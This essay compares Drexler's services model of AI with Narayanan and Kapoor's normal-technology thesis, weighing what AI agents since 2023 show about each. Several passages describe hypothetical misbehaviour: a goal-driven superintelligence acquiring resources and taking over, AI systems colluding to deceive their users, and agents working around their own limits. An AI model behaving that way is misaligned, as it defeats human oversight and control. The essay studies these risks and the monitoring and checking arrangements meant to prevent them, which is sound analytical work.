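# What AI agents since 2023 show about the services and normal-technology pictures of AI

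## What are the two pictures, and what would count as evidence about them?

The services picture and the normal-technology picture are two accounts of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is likely to develop. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, that general AI capability would come from a large and growing collection of task-focused systems. In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies and that its effects would take decades to spread. Both accounts reject the assumption that advanced AI must arrive as one autonomous superintelligence. Since 2023 companies have released AI agents, which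 work through long jobs on their own, and these are the closest thing so far to a test of both accounts.

The assumption goes back at least to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out the dangers in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He worries about an agent that pursues a goal, and he thinks a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. Almost any goal, pursued without limit, gives the agent reason to preserve itself, improve itself and acquire resources, because these help it achieve that goal.

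Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is also known for raising this worry, described in 2017 how it might come true at an ordinary company. In his scenario, engineers train a research system to follow orders. They fix several visible kinds of misbehaviour but miss a hidden one, and they keep scaling up the system while rivals are catching up. In stories like this, the system may well run as many copies at once, which count as one agent because they share one aim and coordinate well.

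Drexler wrote for the people who held this view. His report grew out of documents he circulated between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. He wanted to show that very capable AI need not take the form of a mind with goals of its own. In his services model, called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), general intelligence belongs to the whole collection of services, which includes the service of developing new ones. Customers can still order an agent, but progress does not depend on agents.

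Narayanan and Kapoor had a broader target, since they oppose both utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI as something like a separate species. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they reduced the thesis to the claim that a long causal chain leads from a more capable model to a changed society, and that people can intervene at many steps along it. Underlying this is a distinction, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, between capability, which is roughly what a system is able to do, and power, which is roughly how much of the world it gets to affect. Many of the limits on power lie outside the system, so an AI does not remove them by redesigning itself.

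Both accounts bear on whether a world of many limited AI systems could keep any single one from dominating. Drexler's argument that it could is technical. AI services compete, some criticise what others propose, and some provide security. He thinks a world well prepared in this way could withstand even an untrustworthy superintelligent agent that appeared later. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on human institutions. Doctors, for example, work under malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation, all of which remain in place when a better chatbot comes out. Either kind of check could fail while the other held. If both failed, because a few systems acted as one and people handed over control quickly, the older worry about a single dominant system would regain much of its force.

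### From translating a contract to running the contract office

Suppose a company sends a German lease to an AI system and gets back an English translation, which completes the job. Drexler would call the system a service, meaning one that delivers a bounded result for a task, with bounded resources, in bounded time. Translation is his own example. He chose it partly because the job has a clear end and partly because doing it superbly might still take deep knowledge of law, history or engineering.

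Now suppose the company hands over all of its contract work. The AI system reads incoming mail, drafts terms, follows up on signatures, detects when a supplier has missed a deadline and decides how to respond, and it continues this work the next month. This is an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions, using tools and reacting to the results. If the same underlying model could also keep the company's books or repair its website without being built for those jobs, the system is a general agent.

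Such an agent usually uses a foundation model, which a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts or prompts for many tasks. Model providers, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, train these models and supply them to others. Some providers publish a model's trained parameters, making it an open-weight model that anyone with the hardware can run and modify. A model by itself only turns an input into an output, so the contract agent also needs a scaffold, the software that connects the model to the mailbox, stores notes on earlier events, supplies instructions and runs the model in a loop. A bigger job may need an orchestrator, a model or program that gives the translation to one agent and the deadlines to another and then combines their results.

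The time horizon of such a system is the length of the tasks it can manage. Researchers measure it by how long the tasks would take a skilled person, and always at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person four hours. The four hours are the person's working time, not the model's running time.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use, along with the changes in habits, organisations and rules that use requires. For example, the company's lawyers learn which drafts to trust, and its insurer agrees to cover them. Alignment means that the agent's own aims match what people intend. Control means that outside measures keep the agent's effects within limits. An example is a rule that no contract goes out without a manager's signature, which can work whether the agent's aims are good or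 bad. Recursive improvement is the loop Good had in mind, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds up development further. Drexler accepts that this loop could run fast, but he places it in the research process as a whole rather than in an agent that rewrites itself.

### Three properties that can come apart

Bostrom describes a single superintelligence with general abilities and an unlimited goal, while Drexler describes many services that have limited tasks and tend to be specialised. A system can resemble Drexler's services in one respect and Bostrom's superintelligence in another, as most of the systems people now use do, so the two pictures are not ends of a single scale.

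Whether a job is bounded depends on how its operator sets it up, including what result the operator asks for, how much money and computing the job may use, and when it stops. Translating the lease is a bounded job and running the contract office is an open-ended one, though the same model might do both. Whether the system stays within the operator's limits is a separate question that has to be answered by observation.

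A system's generality can vary independently of whether its job is open-ended. The company could have its lease translated by a program trained only on legal texts or by a general chatbot. Both would produce one translated lease, but only the chatbot could go on to do a tax return. A program that buys electricity for a factory year after year has an open-ended job but no other skill.

Another question is whether agents fail independently. If a thousand companies bought contract agents from developers who had trained different models on different data, a tendency to misread penalty clauses would hurt only one developer's customers. If all thousand agents run on the same model, they will probably all misread the clause, and an agent checking another's drafts will tend to miss the same errors. Independence is a separate matter from specialisation. A thousand copies of one specialised legal translator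 share its flaws, while general models trained separately by rival providers may have different ones. Independence is also a matter of degree, because different instructions or further training can make copies of a model behave somewhat differently. How differently they behave has to be measured.

The hope that systems will check one another depends largely on their independence. Drexler's argument relies on diversity and competition among the providers of services, and counting the systems in operation doesn't measure either. Boundedness protects in a different way, because a system that has finished its job and stopped has no use for more resources, however many copies of it there are. So a world of bounded copies might be safe from takeover but exposed to one flaw everywhere at once, while a world of open-ended independent agents would be protected from a shared flaw but exposed to takeover.

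This confusion arose in a 2023 online debate about how well Drexler's report had aged, in which readers were largely arguing about different properties of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. One participant said AI was moving towards the unified entity of Yudkowsky's stories, because every copy of GPT-4 had the same memories and roughly the same values, and the model was not modular. Another replied that GPT-4 was a bounded service of the kind Drexler had described, because it did not plot or coordinate with its copies over long-term goals. Both had a good point, since GPT-4 as most people used it in 2023 was bounded, general and heavily copied.

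### What counts as evidence

Only events that happen after a claim is made can test it. Drexler's report came out in January 2019, about a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, so almost the entire history of such models is evidence for or against its claims. Narayanan and Kapoor published on 15 April 2025, when they had already seen how people took up ChatGPT, so nothing that happened in 2023 or 2024 can confirm their thesis. That leaves about eighteen months of evidence by October 2026, which is not much for a thesis about decades. It is enough to show a sudden transformation, if there was one, but a year and a half without one would fit many views besides theirs.

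A correct forecast is also weak evidence for one side if the other side made it too. Drexler expected researchers to go on using deep learning, and they did, but the people he was arguing against expected the same. The existence of millions of running AI systems is weak evidence as well, because the single-agent stories had always allowed for copies. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between an event's probability under one account and its probability under the rival account. If both probabilities are 90%, the ratio is 1 and the event favours neither side. If one is 90% and the other 30%, the event favours the first by three to one. The natural rival to Drexler's account is the Bostrom and Yudkowsky picture, and the natural rival to Narayanan and Kapoor's is *AI 2027*, a scenario of imminent superintelligence that appeared two weeks before their essay. Actual probabilities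 are mostly missing. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome and did not try to attach probabilities, so the comparison often comes down to judging which side an event should have surprised more.

Both accounts mix recommendations with forecasts. Drexler devotes a chapter to explaining that his model describes how people develop AI and also prescribes how they should. Narayanan and Kapoor call theirs a description, a prediction and a prescription. If the recommendations and forecasts aren't separated, no outcome can count against such an account, because when developers keep AI within narrow limits the forecast came true, and when they don't, they ignored the advice. Separating the two before looking at what happened avoids this problem. "Developers should give AI systems bounded tasks" is a recommendation, so it isn't refuted when developers do otherwise, and any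 resulting accidents may strengthen the case for it. But developers' behaviour can count against Drexler's further claim that they would have remarkably little incentive to build risky self-transforming agents.

What a model can do also differs from what people do with it. Narayanan argues, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, that evaluating a model does not show whether products built on it are useful. Usage figures can mislead too. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors reported using AI, but that total included the transcription of dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. Capable models can be adopted slowly, so a record test score does not refute a forecast of slow diffusion. The same caution applies to the services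 picture. A company may sell a narrow product that runs on a very general model, and such a product provides evidence about boundedness but hardly any about specialisation.

None of this helps much when a claim is too vague to be proved wrong. The participant in the 2023 debate who had proposed an update to Drexler's model, and who thought parts of it had held up well, wrote that people rarely make unambiguous predictions that anyone can score, and that comparing Drexler with other forecasters would be much easier if Drexler had done so. Part of the problem is that many claims in the 2019 report are about what need not happen, such as that recursive improvement need not involve self-modifying agents and that intelligent systems need not have open-ended goals. One working counterexample to the single-agent picture is enough to establish such a claim, and no number of agents can refute it.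 Evidence from agents can count against only the report's claims about what is likely or what comes first.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar problem, which they partly admit when they call their core thesis "almost tautological" for anyone who already shares their view of cause and effect. But they write in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

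## What did Drexler's services model predict?

Drexler also begins with recursive improvement, which he argues does not require a machine that rewrites itself. In section 1 of his report, he describes AI research as a set of loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and designing chips. None of these requires a system that is good at everything. If AI can eventually do any human task, it can do each of these, and every task it takes over speeds up work on the others. Good's intelligence explosion could then happen across a research field without any single system improving itself.

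Some of this automation already existed when Drexler wrote. In 2017 several groups published programs that searched for better network designs or training settings. People still had to decide what the programs should search through, and he expected fundamental advances to depend on human insight for some time. He thought even narrow automation could matter because it makes human ideas quicker to build and test.

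In section 11, Drexler argues that AI will speed up ordinary AI research before anyone can build the self-improving agent of Bostrom's story. A machine that can redesign itself has to be good at designing AI systems, and its developers will have had weaker versions first, which they would naturally use for AI research. How reassuring this is depends on how long the field has such tools before anyone can build the agent. Ten years with superb research tools would prepare the field much better than two months, and Drexler says explicitly that his model assumes nothing about pace.

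Drexler also thinks AI can develop quickly under human oversight. Research into better algorithms does not act on the world, so it can run fast with little supervision. Applications do, but their developers have to consult people anyway to make a product that does what people want. It also helps that learning can be separated from competence in software. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because of what he can already do, and in people the two abilities are hard to separate. But a company can train a system, stop the training and release a version that stays fixed while customers use it.

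### A service that makes other services

Drexler treats general intelligence as the ability to develop new abilities. Suppose a farmer wants a program that spots a rare plant disease, and none exists. In a services world, some AI systems would interpret the request and ask the farmer questions, others would design and train the detector, and others would test it, monitor it in the field and upgrade it. The detector could do nothing else, but the systems that produced it could go on to produce a tutor or a bridge-design program, so together they would be as general as anything could be.

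Drexler writes in section 13 that the "C" in CAIS (for "comprehensive") is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI, or artificial general intelligence. This is partly a matter of definition. If someone names a useful thing that an AGI could do and the services could not, then the services aren't comprehensive yet. No observation can refute that kind of equivalence, so it predicts nothing. His testable claim is that people will find it easier to build the collection of services than to build the agent.

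Drexler defends that claim mainly in sections 12 and 13, where he considers two reasons for thinking that AGI agents are unavoidable. One is that self-improving AI would produce them more or less automatically, which his account of research is meant to rule out. The other is that they would be too useful for anyone to resist building. He replies that customers value an AI system for driving the car or proving the theorem, and no particular service needs every possible competence. He thinks that putting all the competences into one agent, along with the machinery for developing more, would make the engineering harder and gain nothing. That agent's goals would also have to motivate every useful task, which is harder to get right than aligning one task at a time.

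Drexler uses "AGI agent" to mean an opaque system that modifies itself and pursues goals in the world, with its development process contained inside it. The contract agent in the previous section doesn't fit this definition if its underlying model stays fixed between releases and the company sets its goals, even if the model can do many jobs. Strong sales of general agents would count against the supporting claim that combining many skills in one system brings no advantage, but they would not by themselves show that Drexler was wrong about AGI agents as he defines them.

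The appearance of a true AGI agent would not settle whether Drexler was right either. He predicted that the practical incentives to build one would be weak, but wrote in section 12 that AGI will probably be built anyway "unless actively prevented", because so many people dream of building it and good AI services would make it easier. Testing his view would require looking at why developers built the agent. His account of the incentives holds up if they did it for scientific glory, but fails if paying customers found that the agent did the work better or more cheaply than a set of services.

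### Why he expected specialists

In section 21, Drexler uses Google's translation systems to show that a system with a specialised job need not have narrow knowledge. Google had trained one network to translate in both directions between 12 pairs of languages, and it came reasonably close to the best single-pair systems without using more parameters than they did. Sentences that meant the same thing in different languages had similar representations inside the network. It had in effect acquired some knowledge of meaning, which it used only to translate text.

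Training examples and measures of success defined the task of translation and kept it within bounds, so nobody had to write a formal definition. Drexler expected many other tasks to work like this, though he left open how many. He also warned that the same broad understanding that translation requires would be enormously dangerous if an autonomous corporation used it to maximise its profits.

Drexler's own translation example is also weak evidence against his view. One network did work that would otherwise have needed a separate model for each language pair, and it did so without being larger. This is a small case of a general system replacing specialized ones.

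Drexler's positive case for specialists, in section 38, is an analogy with human organisations. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants, engineers and salespeople, who learned their skills separately and in parallel, because knowing organic chemistry is little help with accounting. The company can do things that no single employee can. He thought similar considerations would apply to machine learning, and gave the mixture-of-experts model as a technical example. In this kind of network, one component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small subnetworks. These "experts" all start out alike and specialise during training, without anyone assigning their specialties.

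But those experts sit inside a single model and learn together. They show that dividing labour is efficient, but not whether the divisions will fall between separate products that different people can inspect and replace. Drexler recognises this difference, and objects that building a complex task into a black box only reproduces the task's structure where nobody can see it. That is a good reason to prefer visible structure but a weaker reason to expect it, since developers may accept opaque systems if they are cheap. The analogy with people is also imperfect. People specialise largely because they learn slowly and cannot copy skills from one another, while one AI system can acquire another's skill through a software download, as Drexler points out in section 16.

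Drexler's clearest prediction was about generality. He wrote of the AI of his day that "generality is a challenge, not a default," and he expected diminishing returns from any attempt to make a single system cover the full range of human knowledge. He found it hard to imagine what generalisation on that scale could mean.

A system with many specialised services needs a way to find the right one for each task. In section 39, Drexler proposes picturing all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service is a tile that covers a region of that space. A face recogniser is a small tile, and a general image classifier is a larger one. A gap between tiles represents tasks that no existing service can do. Those tasks go to a slower and more expensive layer of systems that develop new services.

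He meant this partly as a picture and partly as engineering. Neural networks already represent words, images and products as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and measure the similarity of two vectors *q* and *k* by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (*q* · *k*) / (|*q*| |*k*|)

A value near 1 means the two vectors are close, and in a space with many dimensions two unrelated vectors usually give a value near 0. If *q* represents a task and each *k* represents a service, the system picks the services with the highest values. Drexler pointed out that searches like this already worked at scale. One algorithm could find the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds, and the Chinese retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products.

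In the tiling picture, a single tile can cover any number of tasks. A model that handles most office work would be one very large tile, so the picture fits general models about as well as specialists. Drexler did draw one testable conclusion, that matching tasks to services well would make it less urgent to broaden individual models. If developers kept spending heavily to broaden their models even with good matching available, that would count against him.

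### Keeping the systems from conspiring

A world of many AI systems is safer than a world with one only if the many don't act together. People who worried about superintelligence had argued that very intelligent systems might work out that others like them exist, reason in the same way, and cooperate in deceiving their users. Drexler replies in section 20 that collusion is fragile. Colluding is harder when there are many different actors, when some have opposed aims, when each makes a single decision without seeing the others' choices, and when the plan fails if some of them defect.

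Drexler thinks that developers would choose the second set of conditions anyway. To get good answers, they would ask several different systems to propose them and several more to criticise the proposals, and any one critic can expose a deception. They would give each system only the information its task requires. They would also use fixed copies without memory, so each decision would be separate and the systems would have no history on which to build a conspiracy. Drexler adds that a system clever enough to infer that others like it exist would also infer that systems unlike it exist, and would see that a conspiracy was risky.

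Critics are more likely to expose a misleading answer between them if they are different from one another. Suppose each critic has a 50% chance of exposing it. If five critics succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If the five are copies with the same blind spot, the chance stays at 50%. Section 20 makes a conditional argument about how a builder can prevent collusion. It becomes a forecast only if we add the claim that the safe arrangement is also the convenient one, so builders will tend to choose it. That claim is the one to check against how people actually build systems of agents.

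### The risks he accepted and the questions he left open

Drexler takes the risks of his model seriously in section 14, "The AI-services model brings ample risks". Services that can build anything can build dangerous agents. They can also help people who intend harm, or please the people they harm, as with games that AI has made more addictive. He concedes that a set of connected services might start to behave like an agent although nobody designed it to, and he calls for more study of when this happens, because there is no sharp line between agents and other systems. He seems most troubled that people may deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. He expected the ordinary risks, including failures and economic disruption, to arrive sooner than most people thought.

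Drexler's answer to the extreme risks is preparation. Bostrom had written that a superintelligence would have "superpowers" in areas such as hacking and strategy, which he defined as abilities far beyond those of everyone else combined. Drexler observes in sections 31 and 32 that an agent has no superpowers in this sense if its opponents have comparable AI. So he imagines defenders who use advanced services to work out possible attacks in advance, deploy security systems with far more resources than any attacker, and monitor who has dangerous physical capabilities. He admits that this sketch raises more questions than it answers. It also requires the services to arrive first and people to use the time well.

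Drexler expected people to want AI systems that plan and act in the world, though readers have sometimes taken him to predict a world without agents. His example is the self-driving car, which acts alone on the road but learns through a central process that pools the whole fleet's experience.

Drexler also made no forecast about how many companies would control AI. In section 34 he wrote that automated research is compatible with many independent groups or with strong centralisation, and that rapid progress with proprietary tools could open a wide gap between the leader and the rest. He did expect, in section 33, that no single AI system would have more capability than all the AI outside it, but one company could control many systems. One commenter in the 2023 debate thought that people commonly misread the report on this point, and remembered Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the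 whole ecosystem of services existing on one floor of the building of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. That remark is only a recollection, but it is consistent with section 34. A handful of dominant providers would therefore not refute the services model, although they could weaken the diversity on which section 20 relies.

### Drexler's own verdict in 2023

In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler reviewed most of the report section by section and recorded how each had fared. Overall, he judged that the abstract model still fitted reality quite well, even though large language models were very unlike anything he had anticipated.

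The main surprise concerned specialisation. Drexler wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single general technology was now translating, summarising, writing code and answering medical questions. He did not regard this as a defeat, because developers still adapt general models to particular roles, through further training or instructions, so that they perform better, cost less and behave more reliably. On this view, generality makes specialisation easier. That is a fair point about products, but the 2019 argument was that the underlying competences would be separate as well. Some participants in the debate that year had taken the report to predict a separate model for each task, and others had replied, citing section 21, that Drexler never said the systems would have narrow knowledge. Given what Drexler later said he had envisioned, the first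 group was closer to the truth than the report's wording suggests.

Drexler conceded more about agents. After seeing language models, he thought that general agents were more directly accessible than he had believed, and that people would probably build them. He accepted that the argument from complexity in section 13 had been weakened significantly, though not decisively, because a single system had turned out to have very broad abilities that nobody had to assemble. (A critic made the further argument that one model's training cost can be spread over many tasks.) He also found one aspect of language models "far from reassuring", because a model with no goals of its own can still imitate a character who has them, and with the wrong instructions it might act out the worst behaviour that people had feared from agents.

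Other developments pleased him. Models had learned a great deal about the world from text, with little or no need to act in it, which made him less worried about training AI through extensive trial and error. They could predict what people would approve of, as he had hoped. Developers had begun to use AI feedback to train AI, in line with his account of research. He also noted that developers can make copies of a model differ through further training and instructions, and can choose whether to give models lasting memory or let them communicate with each other. He is right, but these options offer protection only if developers use them.

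So he changed his mind about how hard it is to build a general agent, but not about whether anyone needs one. He knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable or safer than an organisation of task-focused ones, and he attributed the ambition to build them to inertia, anthropomorphism and bragging rights. By then he preferred to call the alternative "open agency", which has fairly stable patterns of delegation instead of the tiling picture's loose market of services. The review skips sections 26 to 37, some of which he considered too broad and forward-looking to summarise. The skipped sections include his claims about centralisation, services arriving before agents, and people keeping control of strategic decisions, so he gave no verdict on several of the questions that agents have since made pressing.

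He did add some new expectations. He thought it very likely that the best general-purpose language models would use several models, even for language tasks. He expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models. They would eventually do the work of a well-behaved general agent while remaining easier to direct and monitor. Their goals would be diffuse and limited, so their failures would be milder. He expected the main threat to come from people acting out of malice, a desire for power or irresponsibility.

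The review vindicates Drexler's report more as a description of AI than as a prediction. The description still applied to a technology that Drexler did not foresee, which is some credit to it. But it fits both a thousand specialized systems and one general model, so it is little help in predicting which of them to expect, and where Drexler did make a prediction, he expected the specialized systems.

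### Claims to check

Some of Drexler's expectations are hard to score because of their wording. In section 29, he wrote that broad services at a superintelligent level "will (or readily could)" come before agents at that level. Even if agents arrived first, it could still be true that services readily could have come first. Evidence can count against the claims in the table. Two of them date from the 2023 review, so GPT-4 itself is not evidence for them.

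| Claim | Date | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research through many separate tools, and no self-modifying agent drives the process (sections 1, 10 and 11) | 2019 | Gains come from automating particular research tasks, with people or separate systems directing the whole | One agent runs most of the work of building its own successor |
| Broad ability comes from combining narrower systems (sections 38 and 39) | 2019 | Separately developed specialists do most tasks better or more cheaply than general models | One general model replaces specialists in many unrelated fields |
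| Customers have little practical reason to want general agents with open-ended goals (section 12) | 2019 | Buyers choose bounded tools even when open-ended agents are on sale | Buyers pay more for open-ended agents because they do the work better |
| Developers find it natural to use diverse systems that check one another and share little memory (section 20) | 2019 | Products routinely use critics with different training and separate information | Copies of one model check each other's work and share a memory |
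| People hand over fast tactical decisions but keep strategic ones (section 27) | 2019 | Managers and officials use AI advice and still make the large decisions | Competition pushes organisations to let AI set their strategy |
| The best general language systems use several models, even for language tasks | 2023 | Leading products divide language work among different models | A single model does nearly all the work in leading products |
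| Harmful actions by people are a greater threat than AI systems acting on their own | 2023 | The most serious incidents trace back to misuse or recklessness | The most serious incidents begin with agents doing things that nobody asked for, despite reasonable precautions |

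## What does the normal-technology thesis predict, and how have its two most precise forecasts fared?

While Drexler mostly forecast how people would build AI, Narayanan and Kapoor forecast what happens after it is built. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that AI would take decades to transform the economy and society. They argued that a better model has to pass through several stages before it changes much, and that there is a limit to how fast each stage can go.

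### From a new method to a changed workplace

The first stage is the invention of methods, such as large language models, that make AI capable of more. Narayanan and Kapoor see limits even at this stage. The number of AI papers was doubling in less than two years, but they suspect that a crowded field makes it harder for new ideas to displace old ones, and they point out that researchers neglected neural networks for decades. AI also can't gain knowledge by reading if nobody has that knowledge yet. Finding out whether a drug or an economic policy works may take experiments on people, and they doubt that societies will let AI developers run many more such experiments.

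Developers then have to turn the method into a product that works outside the laboratory. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which a better car could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But this took over two decades because safety limited how much each new version could drive.

Early adoption comes next, when people try the products and learn what they are good for. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the pair's September 2025 restatement, reports that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day.

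The slowest stage is adaptation, in which organisations and laws change to suit the technology. Narayanan's favourite example is the electric factory. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric power source and gained little. They gained much more once they realised that they could bring electricity to each machine and so lay out the whole building around an assembly line. That took 40 years and required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers.

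The two authors think that faster progress in the laboratory makes little difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four stages take 3, 3, 6 and 20 years, or 32 in all. If AI research became so fast that the first stage took no time, the total would fall only to 29. The guide argues, without the arithmetic, that impacts will be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of the thesis. But this follows only if the later stages still take as long. A sufficiently capable AI might also design the products, teach the users and reorganise the firm, and much of the two authors' argument with their critics is about whether it could.

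### Control as a safety method and as a job

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that doing so doesn't look especially hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. The guide points out that this safety argument hardly overlaps with the economic one, so a reader can accept either and reject the other.

Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of two familiar approaches to safety: making a model so well behaved that it can take safety decisions itself, and having a person approve every action it takes. They think that under the second approach, either the person approves actions without properly checking them or the system loses out to a cheaper, less safe competitor. They prefer methods between these extremes, such as auditing a system before release and monitoring it for unexpected behaviour. They also want developers to follow the principle of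 least privilege, which gives a system only the access its job requires.

Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into giving up passwords. A model that helps write an email would need a lot of information about its user to distinguish fraud from marketing, and giving it that information would create a new risk of leaks. Email filters and browser warnings don't depend on the model's judgment. This is a good argument about people who misuse AI, but it applies less easily to an agent that works around its own limits, because phishing defences are designed for attackers of ordinary skill and a very capable agent might be more skilled than that.

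Control is also what they expect people to do for a living, as AI takes over more of the rest. Narayanan developed this idea in a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul in July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), where he compared the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator. The crane does the heavy lifting and the operator stays in charge. In a 2026 interview with the magazine Persuasion, he divided cognitive work into three roughly equal parts, which are deciding what to do, executing it and delivering a result that someone will answer for. AI compresses the middle part. If execution takes a third of an engineer's time and AI makes it *s* times faster, her output rises by a factor of

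1 / (2/3 + 1/(3*s*))

which never exceeds 1.5, however large *s* becomes.

That ceiling holds only as long as people do the deciding and delivering. Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan, asked why new companies could not organise themselves around agents that also judge which problems are worth solving and test the results. Narayanan's answer relies heavily on the need for somebody to be responsible for what a company releases. But the law and the company's owners determine how much checking that responsibility requires. If the savings were large enough, owners might accept liability for work that nobody had checked, and people would then have only formal control over it.

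### One system or many?

The normal-technology thesis doesn't require AI to consist of many separate systems. The guide applies it to everything people call AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that general models have made some products, including translators, trivial to build. They deny this only for high-stakes work, where errors have serious consequences and developers can't easily simulate real conditions. Their claim is about how much work a product needs beyond its model. The thesis would still hold if a single general model supplied every product in the economy, as long as companies and regulators took decades to adapt.

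In the keynote, Narayanan came closer to making a forecast about specialisation. He said that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, being automated and handling high-stakes work. A general agent can do a low-stakes job alone or help a person with a high-stakes one. On his account, automating a high-stakes job still requires purpose-built software, which would leave room for something like Drexler's specialists.

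His evidence is the difference between accuracy and reliability. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of its tasks, in which case a company can assign it only those. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing on any task, in which case it has only about a 3% chance of completing ten in a row. The benchmarks his team examined did not distinguish between these cases, so the team measured whether agents performed consistently, coped with small changes in their surroundings, could detect their own failures, and failed in recoverable ways. Among models that three leading companies had released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan hopes that reliability will keep improving, in which case his rule may not last.

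The essay treats the distribution of AI as a policy question. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent any one group from concentrating power, often by making powerful AI more widely available. If a few companies came to supply everyone with AI, that would go against their recommendation but would not disprove their forecast.

Even sympathetic readers have struggled to tell what kind of AI the thesis assumes. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader worried about overestimating how capable AI could be under the thesis. The reader had understood Narayanan to expect AI to take over most of the decisions of someone like Apple's Tim Cook, which seems to require more than modest tools.

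### Could anything refute it?

Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis almost tautological, which invites the objection that no event could count against it. The guide gives this objection some support. They describe the core of the thesis as a "very weak claim" about cause and effect, and say that anyone who shares it already subscribes to the thesis. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They also hold that human choices could lead to radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*, so even that scenario might not refute their account of cause and effect.

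Some of the thesis's core claims can be tested. "AI as Normal Technology" says that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. For benefits this is nearly true by definition, since people have to use a technology to benefit from it. For risks it could easily be false, and an agent that did serious harm during testing, before release, would be a counterexample. The claim that better technical design can't remove outside limits would be hard to maintain if whole industries reorganised themselves within two or three years of a leap in capability.

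The essay also makes predictions meant to help people tell whether AI is behaving like normal technology. The guide adds another, given in answer to the *AI 2027* team, that the world in 2027 will look pretty much like it did in 2025. This conflicts with *AI 2027*, but "pretty much" has no measure attached, and most people who expect AI to transform the world in the 2030s would have made the same prediction.

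Narayanan has given more prominence over time to the admission that recursive improvement would make the thesis more likely to be wrong. In 2025 the admission appeared in a footnote, while the main text applied the framework even to AI that improves itself. He opened the 2026 keynote by calling the framework correct "unless and until" there is some future discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive improvement.

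But he also set a high bar for that. If a company announced that its AI had built its own successor, he said, the AI might only have proposed thousands of small changes and kept whatever worked, which older software could already do in a simpler form. Or it might have replaced the creativity of the worldwide research community. He expects AI to improve in ways that a computer can verify, such as speed and efficiency, long before it matches human creativity. He does not think even a very capable system would cure cancer overnight, because clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years.

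If AI systems regularly had original ideas in fields where nobody can check the answer automatically, Narayanan would lose one of his main reasons for calm. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, cites an OpenAI model that had just disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Two months later, Narayanan conceded that there might be a few counterexamples in narrow areas of mathematics. But mathematics is unusually easy to check, so these results fit his prediction better than the critic suggests.

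### The reply from the AI 2027 team

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025) objects to the economic argument mainly on the grounds that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters. Their essay draws on about 50 kinds of system that make predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and reports that most still use decades-old statistical methods. It also describes a sepsis detection tool that missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The AI Futures Project replies that a hospital has to buy such a tool, install it and train its staff, whereas a doctor can just open ChatGPT. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The American Medical Association survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite puts use for second opinions at only 12%. The two figures answer different questions, and neither measures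 how often doctors changed their minds.

A more damaging objection is that the important users in the *AI 2027* scenario are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. If laboratories use their own models to speed up research, they may reach superintelligence while hospitals are still deciding whether to adopt AI. The new system could then help remove obstacles elsewhere, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. With the invented numbers above, the first stage would shorten the 20-year stage. In mid-2025 the team expected this feedback loop to start within 2 to 10 years.

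They also doubt that the speed limits are fixed. They attribute the two decades that self-driving cars took to how inefficiently machines learn from data, since a teenager learns to drive in a few months, and they note that this could improve. They have a point about learning, but people already know and accept roughly how dangerous new human drivers are, and they need evidence that a new type of driver is safe. Showing that crashes are rare takes a lot of driving, however quickly the car learned.

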